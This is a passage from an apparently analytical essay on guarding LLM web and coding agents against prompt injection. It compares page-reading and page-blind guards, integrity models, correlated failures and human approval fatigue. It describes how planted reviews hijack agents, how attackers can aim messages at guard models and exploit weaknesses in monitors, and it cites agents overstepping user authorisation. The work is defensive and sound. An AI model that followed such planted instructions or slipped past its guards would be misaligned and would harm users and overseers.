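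*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement that might seem more reasonable. Under "judgment integrity", a decision may depend on task-relevant content but not on adversarial manipulation that is irrelevant to the task. This makes sense for an agent choosing shoes, whose decision should depend on the price and size but not on a planted instruction.

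For a guard, however, the relevant fact is whether the page is hostile. Let H(p) be 1 for a hostile page and 0 for a harmless one. For a given task and action, a verdict that depends only on H(p) leaves four possible guards:

| Guard | Harmless page | Hostile page |
|---|---|---|
| Always permits | allow | allow |
| Always refuses | hold | hold |
| Always wrong | hold | allow |
| Always right | allow | hold |

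A guard is useful only if it is always right, so judgment integrity for a guard amounts to perfect detection. The requirement does not specify how to achieve this.

### Integrity levels

Biba's integrity model, which dates from the 1970s, leads to the same difficulty. It assigns levels of trust to data and to the programs that use it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply two of its rules to AI agents:

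- A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data.
- A program may not write to anything above its current level.

An agent that has read an untrusted web page therefore may not authorize a sensitive action. Under these rules, a guard that has to read the same page may not authorize it either, because reading the page lowers the guard to the page's low integrity level, and the gateway's permission is at a higher level.

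*SPA* (2026) builds this principle into a system that labels data much as Rajani and colleagues' provenance tracking does. In that system, a model's summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, and a guard's verdict resembles a one-word summary of the page. In the formal model of *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a separate language model can answer questions about untrusted content, but the paper makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker chooses the answers.

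A developer can still endorse the guard's verdict as trusted, but such exceptions weaken the guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for the plans that agents write as code. If a plan contains no exceptions for untrusted data, the guarantee holds even when an attacker fully controls the model, as long as the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and placed checks on sensitive actions. The two attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests both relied on plans with such exceptions. The planner in that system at least chooses its exceptions before it encounters untrusted data, whereas a page-reading guard decides what to trust after reading the attacker's text.

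### Can anyone verify the guard?

Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to rules written in an agent's prompt and concluded that the rules meet none of them. They argue that a monitor has to be outside the model. A separate guard is outside the agent's model, but its decisions also come from a model, which has the same difficulties. When they tested coding agents, they found that a model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled.

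The guard model's size is part of the problem. Anderson considered 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too many to analyse completely, and the smaller version of WARD has 0.8 billion parameters. The code that runs the model may be short, but the parameters determine which pages it flags. A reviewer cannot read the parameters as rules and confirm that every hostile page leads to "hold".

Test scores do not fill this gap, because a test covers only a tiny share of the possible pages. A pop-up of 20 words, each chosen from a list of 1,000, could have 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible texts. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the 3,000 samples in WARD's main test.

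If a guard catches all n attacks in a random sample, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a sample of 1,500 attacks, that bound is about 0.2%. The bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the sample. An attacker searches for attacks that the guard misses, and can reuse one many times after finding it.

A low failure rate can rise quickly when attackers make repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where prompt injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures describe an agent rather than a guard, but a guard's score on a fixed test also understates the risk if attackers can keep trying.

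A simple rule, such as letting the agent send the shopper's address only to one named shop, is easier to verify. A reviewer can check how the code compares destinations, and the result holds for every web page because the page is not an input. Noninterference therefore makes verification easier and also helps prevent tampering.

Even monitors made from ordinary code can fall short of the requirements. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor that uses no language model in its decisions and computes its answer from a single string. The paper concedes that only a text-matching component currently meets the verification requirement, that an adversary can get around this component, and that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof. *Causality Laundering* argues that ARM meets all three requirements, but this depends on there being no other path to the tools. Developers need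 to check that assumption, because file writes went through the shell in Li and colleagues' tests. With ordinary code, a reviewer can at least look directly for a path the monitor misses or a faulty comparison.

### What depends on the verdict?

A guard that fails Anderson's requirements may still be worth running. Firewalls and malware scanners also read data from attackers, and people have good reasons to use them. Ptacek and Newsham evaded every intrusion detection product they tested, but still called intrusion detection an important part of a security system because it complements other protections and can reveal attacks they were not designed to stop. Narisetty and colleagues likewise see value in detectors as one layer of defence.

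The requirements matter when other parts of the system rely on the verdict being correct. If a malware scanner misses a malicious program, the operating system's permissions can still limit what it does. If a page-reading guard misses an attack, any remaining protection depends on what else the developer has put between the agent and the browser.

An attacker can also use a detector's automatic responses to harm its owner. Some of the products in the 1998 tests could block network addresses after an alarm. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could forge an attack that appeared to come from an essential server, causing the system to cut off access to that server. A planted review that makes a guard block an honest shop would work in much the same way.

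They also distinguished systems that "fail open" from systems that "fail closed". If a passive network monitor crashes, traffic continues without it, whereas a good firewall blocks traffic when it fails. WebAgentGuard's rule ends the task unless the guard or the user gives permission, so a developer can make the system fail closed if the guard crashes. Failing closed does not help when a working guard wrongly outputs "allow".

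A developer can find out how much depends on the guard by replacing it with a program that always answers "allow" and asking what a misled agent could then do.

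## How much protection does a guard that can be fooled add?

A guard reduces harm only when it catches an attack that would have worked on the agent. For a single attack, the chance of harm is:

P(harm) = P(agent hijacked) × P(guard misses, given that the agent is hijacked)

This assumes that nothing else checks the action and that the user stops the task after every alarm. The second factor covers only attacks the agent would have followed, while the miss rate in most guard papers covers all the attacks in a test.

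Suppose the agent falls for 10% of attacks and the guard misses 5% overall. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 fool the agent and 50 get past the guard, but these figures don't show how many do both.

| Overlap | Guard's miss rate on attacks that fool the agent | Attacks that succeed | At least one success in 100 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Every attack the guard misses also fools the agent | 50% | 5% | 99% |

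The second row is the worst case, because no more than 5% of attacks can get past a guard that misses 5%. The same two test scores can therefore go with risks that differ tenfold. The last column is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of attacks that succeed and n is the number of tries.

Repeated attacks are rarely independent in practice. In *WARD*, the guard of the same name gave identical results across repeated runs, so a page that gets past it once should get past it again for any shopper with the same request. Agents vary more, so a planted review that fails with one shopper may work on the next. In *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), an undefended browsing agent followed the attack on 797 of 1,091 pages, and the exceptions were largely due to the model's randomness.

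Attackers also improve with practice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one defence's leak rate was 0.4% over 25 rounds of attack but 3.8% over 277 rounds. Applying the 0.4% rate to every later try would greatly underestimate the risk.

### Do the agent and the guard fail on the same attacks?

The published results on VPI-Bench allow a rough check of whether the guard and agent fail independently. If they did, attack success with a guard would equal the undefended rate multiplied by the guard's overall miss rate. Chen and colleagues measured miss rates of 21.57% for GPT-4o and 12.42% for the 8-billion-parameter WebAgentGuard. The table compares the predictions with average attack success over five sites, in percent.

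| Guard | Agent's model | No guard | Predicted with guard | Measured with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 77.0 | 16.6 | 23.9 |
| WebAgentGuard 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| WebAgentGuard 8B | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 77.0 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

With GPT-4o as the guard, attacks on the Claude agent succeeded almost twice as often as they would if the guard and agent failed independently. With WebAgentGuard, attacks did not consistently exceed the rate expected under independence, and those on the Gemini agent succeeded much less often than expected. This may be because WebAgentGuard's special training gave it different weaknesses from those of a general model.

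The comparison is crude because the rates come from separate runs and neither paper reports which attacks fooled both models. A guard running beside an agent may also get more than one chance to catch an attack, if the attack appears at several steps. The result also depends heavily on the attack. WARD barely reduced compromise on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pop-ups, so it must have missed nearly all the attacks that worked on the agent.

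### What is known about shared errors

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) records which cases more than one check missed, but the checks examined proposed actions rather than web pages. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the 560. They both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions, so each judge missed about half of the actions that the other missed.

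A judge paired with ordinary code did better. The code compared each action with 174 text patterns and missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions on its own. Together with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies showed no clear advantage over judges from the same company.

Yang doesn't claim to have proved that the rules and the judges fail independently, and no attacker adapted to either. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions they weren't written for, and a check that misses most attacks adds little even if its weaknesses are different.

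Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that links correlation to joint failure when two safeguards receive the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

- p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates.
- ρ is the correlation between the failures, with 0 for no correlation.

The same formula applies to an agent and its guard. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, the worst case, in which 5% of attacks succeed, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. Yang's pairs of judges had a median correlation of 0.34 or 0.43, depending on whether a request for human review counted as a catch. If an agent and its guard had those correlations, about 2.7% to 3.3% of attacks would succeed, five or six times as many as if their failures were independent.

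Two models can fail together just because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, on two older open models. When they ran one attack twice on an undefended model, the correlation between the two runs in which harmful requests succeeded was 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Multiplying the safeguards' separately measured failure rates underestimated how many attacks got through the full set, in every comparison precise enough to tell.

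They also distinguish between beating each safeguard with its own prompt and beating the whole system with a single prompt, which is what a web attacker has to do. Wording mild enough to pass the guard may be too weak to sway the agent, so fewer prompts would beat both. The adapted pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI are a reason not to rely on this, since the rewriting seems to have made them more persuasive to the agent as well.

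Studies of other tasks also find that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

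The protection a guard adds depends on how often it and the agent fail at the same time. The multiple-choice result is less relevant to this than it looks, because it measures whether two models pick the same wrong answer when both have failed, and a guard facing a hostile page has only one possible wrong answer.

Adding models and taking a vote may not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Stopping the agent whenever any guard objects would keep a guard that spots an attack from being outvoted, but the user would get every guard's false alarms.

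Some evidence also suggests that a model can do well as a guard even if it does badly as an agent. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 55% of the time against an agent running GPT-4.1, yet the same model accurately found and removed injected text when asked to look for it. But PromptArmor usually failed against the rewritten attacks in *WARD*'s tests, so this advantage may not last against an attacker who targets the guard.

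None of these studies recorded for each attack whether a web agent and its own guard both failed. A developer could measure this by running the agent without a guard, keeping the pages that hijacked it, and counting how many of those the guard misses.

### False alarms over a whole task

The guard also checks every harmless page the agent visits. If each step has a false positive rate of f and alarms are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. *WARD* measured f on WebArena, a benchmark of everyday tasks on imitation websites. An agent running GPT-4o took 7,605 steps over 802 tasks, or about 9.5 per task.

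| Guard | False positive rate per step | Ten-step tasks interrupted, if alarms are independent | Measured performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard 8B | 13.12% | about 75% | 7.88% |
| WARD 2B | 0.25% | about 2.5% | 0.25% |

For WebAgentGuard, the predicted interruptions are almost ten times the measured loss in performance, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers counted false alarms by step, assuming that every page in WebArena was harmless. They measured performance by task, with GPT-4o judging whether the agent completed each task with and without the guard.

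An alarm therefore doesn't affect the last column if the agent would have failed the task anyway. If an agent completed only 10% of its tasks, stopping 75% of them at random would lower its success rate by 7.5 percentage points, close to the measured loss. Results with other agents fit this explanation. With Gemini 3 Flash, the false positive rate was about the same, at 13.62%, but the loss was 11.47%. False alarms can interrupt more tasks that a capable agent would have completed, so the loss at a given false positive rate should rise as agents improve.

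Alarms probably also cluster, because a guard that flags a page is likely to flag it again at the next step if the page has barely changed. WebAgentGuard raised about 1,000 alarms in the GPT-4o test, an average of 1.2 per task. If they came in groups of five, they would affect only about 200 of the 802 tasks, or 25%. The published averages don't show how much of the gap comes from clustering and how much from tasks that would have failed anyway.

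Chen and colleagues also tested a setting in which the user confirms a wrongly flagged page once and the agent then carries on. This recovered part of the lost performance, but it gives the user the extra work of answering the prompt, which a measure of completed tasks doesn't count.

### The person who decides after an alarm

The formula at the start of this section assumed that users always stop after an alarm. In WebAgentGuard's design they may approve the action instead. Let m be the guard's miss rate on attacks that hijack the agent, and u the share of correct alarms that the user dismisses:

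P(harm) = P(agent hijacked) × [m + (1 − m)u]

With a 10% hijack rate and m at 5%, harm occurs in 0.5% of attacks if the user never dismisses a correct alarm. If the user dismisses one in ten, harm occurs in 1.45% of attacks, most of which the guard had flagged.

The largest study of such decisions concerns coding commands, not web pages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

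| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, so having a person review every command as well would have reduced the number missed to 110. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

People also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others.

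If shoppers dismissed correct alarms as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, 8.7% of attacks in the example would succeed, compared with 10% without a guard. Shoppers might do better, because they would see a warning that something looks wrong. The testers saw a routine request with no warning, and none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic published the results to support making its classifier the default, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

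A guard that raises many false alarms makes its warnings feel routine. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the guard referred every action, and 42% got through if it referred 64% of actions. The exact figures mean little because Turan assumed how fast people tire and used a difficult set of 125 actions.

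The simulation also included an attacker who hid one harmful action among harmless ones. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard referred 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Attentive people may still miss a defect if they check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents and reports that they ran tests and inspected results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

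*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to web shopping, since its participants supervised agents on interfaces designed to manipulate users. Some missed details in a reduced view of the page, and others watched the agent's conversation instead of the website. These observations come from only a few participants, but they are relevant to what an alarm should show. A shopper who sees only the agent's reassuring summary and a button to continue is unlikely to notice that the agent is sending their address to a stranger's site.

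## Can a guard judge an action without reading the page?

A page-blind guard is a guard model that sees the user's request and the proposed action but not the page content. On the shoe page, it never receives the planted review, so the reviewer cannot tell it directly what verdict to give. Changing the page does not change its verdict on the same task and action, so it can satisfy the noninterference condition that a useful page-reading guard has to violate. Google and Anthropic both use guards of this kind in their products.

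### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google announced the User Alignment Critic in December 2025 as part of Chrome's AI agent. Parker describes how it handles each action:

1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as putting a T-shirt in the shopping cart.
2. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives metadata about the action and decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal.
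3. If the critic approves, Chrome carries out the action.
4. If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

Google chose this design because the planning model has to read web content, which always leaves it open to prompt injection. The critic receives no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot poison it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but its job is also simpler because it only approves or rejects actions. A variant of the critic helps decide which sites the agent may visit.

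Chrome's design borrows from the "dual-LLM pattern", in which one model reads untrusted text and another, which never sees that text, decides what to do. Chrome isolates only the critic. The planning model still reads the page and proposes every action, so an attacker can influence the actions the critic judges.

Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains, although much depends on it. He also gives no miss rate or false positive rate for the critic. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still describes the critic as seeing only metadata and writes that it vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but he gives no test results either. Google runs automated attacks on Chrome's agent and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches, so it may well have such figures internally.

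### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic has published much more about its own guard. Its coding agent, Claude Code, reads files and web pages that an attacker may have written. In auto mode, introduced in 2026, a classifier handles most of the approvals that users used to give one by one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that judges actions without reading the web pages the agent opens. Claude Code runs some actions without a check, including file searches and edits inside the project's folder. It sends most others, such as shell commands and web requests, to a classifier. The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands or requests the agent wants to run. Claude Code removes the tool results, such as the text of a web page, and everything else the agent has written.

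The classifier works in two stages. It first outputs a single token to block or allow the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reads the same input again, reasons in writing and gives a final verdict. If that verdict is to block, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

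Those limits matter because the reason given for a block could also help a misled agent find a version of the action that passes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reason given in most sessions is now just the name of the rule the action broke.

Anthropic removes the tool results because hostile content enters through them. In its example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret settings to an outside address. The classifier can judge that action without reading the file, because the user never asked for it. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

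### The first figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary work, overeager actions and attempts to steal data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared copies of old code when the user may have meant only the local ones.

| Test | Cases | What it measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
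| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the number of dangerous actions that get through. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 checked calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if alarms were independent. Anthropic therefore lets the agent try something else after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

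The 17% figure is nine missed actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. No web page had hijacked the agents behind either set of dangerous actions, although the data-theft attempts resemble what a hijacked agent might do.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding the tool results was therefore probably not the main cause of these misses.

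Anthropic also tried putting the agent's prose and the tool results back into the classifier's input, and the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's account of its actions influence the verdict. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These comparisons, for which Anthropic gives no figures, support removing the text to improve accuracy on overeager actions, but they don't measure how much the removal helps against prompt injection.

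*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions. One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions examined were edits inside the project's folder, which never reach the classifier. Of the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It blocked dangerous actions slightly less often than safe ones, so it did no better than blocking at random.

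Ji and colleagues don't see this as contradicting Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately made their tasks ambiguous. The classifier compares an action with the user's request, so a vague request gives it little to compare against. A shopper who asks a web agent for "something nice for my sister" would cause the same problem for any guard that doesn't read the page.

### What the guard loses

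*What It Is, Not What It Says* explains that a web agent often identifies an element by number, as in "click [1582]", or gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. Without the page, a guard can't tell what a click at a given point would do. The point could be on a button that adds shoes to the basket or on one that deletes the user's account.

A guard that doesn't read the page needs other software to describe the action to it. The easiest description is the button's label, but whoever wrote the page also wrote the label. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) raises this problem for the confirmation messages AI browsers show users. These messages describe the pending action in words from the language model or the page, and an attacker can influence both.

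A page-blind guard has the same problem if its metadata includes labels. It could give different verdicts on two buttons that do the same thing because one is labeled "Continue" and the other "Confirm order". The page would then affect the verdict on an unchanged action, which would violate noninterference.

*The Verifiable Action Card* proposes working out the real action from the page's underlying structure, then checking it again just before the browser carries it out. A guard that doesn't read the page could use the resulting metadata to identify where a button leads. WARD probably never receives link destinations, so this guard could have information that WARD lacks.

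*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing clicks with functions that have structured inputs. For example, a shop might offer a function for buying a specific product in a chosen size, up to a maximum price. A guard could check those inputs without a screenshot, but someone would have to write and maintain the functions for each site.

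Even an exact description of an action can contain an attacker's words. An attacker chooses the web address behind a malicious link and may be able to choose what a misled agent types into a form, and either could include a message for the guard. The browser company Brave uses a guard, called an alignment checker, that receives the user's request and the agent model's response but no raw website content. Brave writes that this reduces the risk of such an attack without eliminating it, because a page can influence the agent's response in a way that attacks the checker. Anthropic gives an attacker fewer places to put a message by removing the agent's prose from its classifier's input, but the classifier still has to read the commands and addresses.

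The guard also cannot determine where a value came from. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, Anthropic's classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better resistance to injection.

### Buying the shoes and sending them back

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy running shoes from one shop, and the planted review leads the agent to send the user's details to another site. A page-blind guard with good metadata would receive something like this:

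- **Request:** buy these running shoes from this shop
- **Action:** submit a form
- **Destination:** a site that does not belong to the shop
- **Contents:** the user's address and phone number

These four lines are enough for the guard to refuse the action. The request doesn't require sending personal details to a second site, so the guard doesn't need to know that the review exists. The attacker can reword the review without changing those lines. To get a different verdict, the attacker would have to make the agent do something else or put a message for the guard in the action itself.

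Now suppose the shoes don't fit, and the user asks the agent to send them back to the returns address on the shop's page. The page gives the shop's address, but a customer's comment gives a different one. The agent books a courier, and the guard receives this:

- **Request:** send the shoes back to the shop's returns address
- **Action:** book a collection
- **Destination:** the courier's site
- **Contents:** deliver to 14 Mill Lane

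The metadata looks the same whether 14 Mill Lane belongs to the shop or to the person who wrote the comment, so the guard has to treat both cases alike. If it allows the booking, the shoes may go to a thief, and if it refuses, it also blocks honest returns. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the input doesn't show who supplied the address, which the guard would need to tell the two cases apart.

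Browsers don't reliably track who supplied each part of a page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* examined 1,270 real web pages and found that the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, because it counts anything a third party's script writes into the page as the site's own content. The paper's system can attribute far more of these elements correctly because it records which script created or changed each one. But it treats whatever the site delivers as the site's own, so a customer's comment stored on a shop's server would probably still count as the shop's.

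### Giving the guard facts instead of text

Anthropic has since given its classifier more information but still withholds tool results from it. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project runs, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether code would be uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination.

Sometimes the agent has to supply the missing information. Anthropic's documentation describes a command that deletes a whole folder but identifies it only by a variable. If the variable's value is not visible to the classifier, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder.

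Ordinary code collects the facts about unsaved changes and upload destinations, so the classifier needn't rely on the agent's account. An answer such as "public" or "private" also can't carry a persuasive message. A browser could likewise report to a web agent's guard whether a form's destination belongs to the shop the user named. Garfinkel's repaired Janus got its facts from the kernel in much the same way.

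Tests with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, suggest that this kind of context helps. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve its classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the project and its data. Anthropic reports that the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed in a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. It also missed about 2% of the attacks the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

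More information improved the classifier in this test, whereas restoring the agent's prose and the tool results had made it worse. The two tests used different cases, so they don't prove that the source of the information made the difference. But the results fit the idea that a few reliable facts help a guard more than a long transcript written by others.

### Adding a guard that does read the page

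Google and Anthropic also run detectors that read what the agent reads. Google's is the Chrome classifier that can block actions based on hostile content. Anthropic's scans tool results before they reach the agent. If it flags a possible injection, it adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

A page-reading detector can warn the agent before it goes wrong. It may also catch an attack whose final action looks normal, such as the false returns address, if the text around the address looks suspicious. A page-blind guard can stop an action that doesn't fit the request even if the page looked harmless, and it can catch the agent's own mistakes when there is no attacker. The table shows which guard has a chance of stopping an attack.

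| | Action doesn't fit the request | Action fits the request |
|---|---|---|
| Page text looks like an attack | Either guard | Page-reading guard |
| Page text looks ordinary | Page-blind guard | Probably neither |

Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either one, because the second layer doesn't read the text that misled the agent. This is an advantage over using two guards that both read the page, where a fake verdict planted in the text could reach both. But an attacker can aim for the last cell of the table by choosing a goal close to the user's task and describing it in ordinary words. Multiplying the two guards' miss rates would therefore understate the risk from an attacker who wrote only attacks like the false returns address.

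Anthropic now uses the same combination for the web agent in its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. A classifier based on auto mode checks actions such as opening a new site or typing text. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives results for attacks that professional testers wrote. Without additional safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With both layers running, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

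Anthropic doesn't report how well the action classifier worked by itself. The page-reading detectors available in November 2025 lowered attack success against an older model, Opus 4.5, only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic has since improved those detectors, so the better results could come from either the detectors or the action classifier.

If the classifier keeps blocking actions, the extension goes back to asking the user about each step, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The user then makes the final decision, but people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval study.

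Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded when Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without these safeguards, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. The testers had optimized the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so we can learn little from their results about an attacker who studies the classifier and adapts to it. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got harmful actions past auto mode.

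## How can a web agent's authority be limited so that a fooled model does less harm?

Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a capability for each file it needed, instead of a license that covered a whole directory. A developer can similarly limit a web agent by fixing which actions a task permits before the agent opens any page. A planted review may still fool the agent, but the agent can then take only the actions that the task permits.

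### The rights needed to buy a T-shirt

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the "Harbour" T-shirt in blue, size M, from one named shop for no more than $25. The user's browser is logged in to the shop, an email account and a bank. An agent that controls this browser can send the user's email, look at the bank balance, change the address on the shop account and buy anything the shop sells. The task needs only these rights:

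- reading the shop's pages
- putting one blue Harbour T-shirt in size M in the basket
- placing one order for at most $25, with the saved card and the saved address

The table shows what an attacker could achieve with complete control of the agent.

| Attacker's goal | With the logged-in browser | With only the rights above |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the user's email | possible | impossible |
| Send the user's address to another site | possible | impossible |
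| Order a $400 jacket | possible | impossible |
| Have the T-shirt delivered to the attacker | possible | impossible |
| Order the T-shirt ten times | possible | impossible |
| Sell the user a poor copy listed under the same name | possible | possible |
| Stop the agent from buying anything | possible | possible |

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the software security company Semgrep, proposes rights of this kind for agents that call tools. An agent would request capabilities for a single task, each listing the resources, the permitted operations and an expiry time. In the article's example, an agent summarizing quarterly reports can read one folder for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete all files, but the server rejects the agent's attempt because the agent has no capability for deleting.

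Most shops don't issue such capabilities. They give the browser a login cookie that covers the whole account, so something between the agent and the shop has to enforce the narrower rights.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome limits the sites an agent can use by origin, which is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. In the design Parker describes, each task has a set of read-only origins, where the agent can read content, and a set of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. For the T-shirt purchase, the shop would be read-writable, a site with a size guide might be read-only, and the bank and the email account would be in neither set. A hijacked agent could not open the user's email or type the user's address into an attacker's form.

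A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so instructions planted in a review cannot reach it directly. But the planning model, which has read the review, proposes the origins. An attacker could therefore use the review to get the planning model to propose a site with a name chosen to suit the task, such as one that sounds like a T-shirt size guide.

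An agent can also leak private data through a web address, for instance by adding the user's phone number to the end of a link and opening it. Chrome uses ordinary code to check the addresses the model writes and allows only known, public ones.

The first version simplifies this design by tracking only the read-writable set. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the limits affect users' tasks before tuning them. With a single set, Chrome cannot mark the size guide as a site the agent may read but not type on. It has to either let the agent act there too or not check which sites the agent reads.

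Chrome's design also hides embedded frames from origins unrelated to the task, which removes many advertisements from the agent's view. But as *What It Is, Not What It Says* points out, the filter misses text that another company's script writes into the shop's own page.

Site-level limits also don't block hostile comments on the permitted shop, a risk Google (2026) describes in a warning to developers of browser agents. The shop's product pages, reviews and address settings may all have the same origin, so an agent allowed to click on one can click on all of them.

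The last step of a purchase needs its own control. Chrome's agent tries to pause before a payment and either get permission or let the user finish. In Google's example, the agent puts T-shirts in the cart and then asks the user to take over. A user who completes the payment can still catch a wrong item or address, but only by checking the order.

### Tracking data between sites

SOPGuard tracks data instead of limiting where the agent can go. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the browser rule that a script from one origin cannot read another origin's data. An agent can break this rule without any script, because it remembers what it read on one site and can type it into another.

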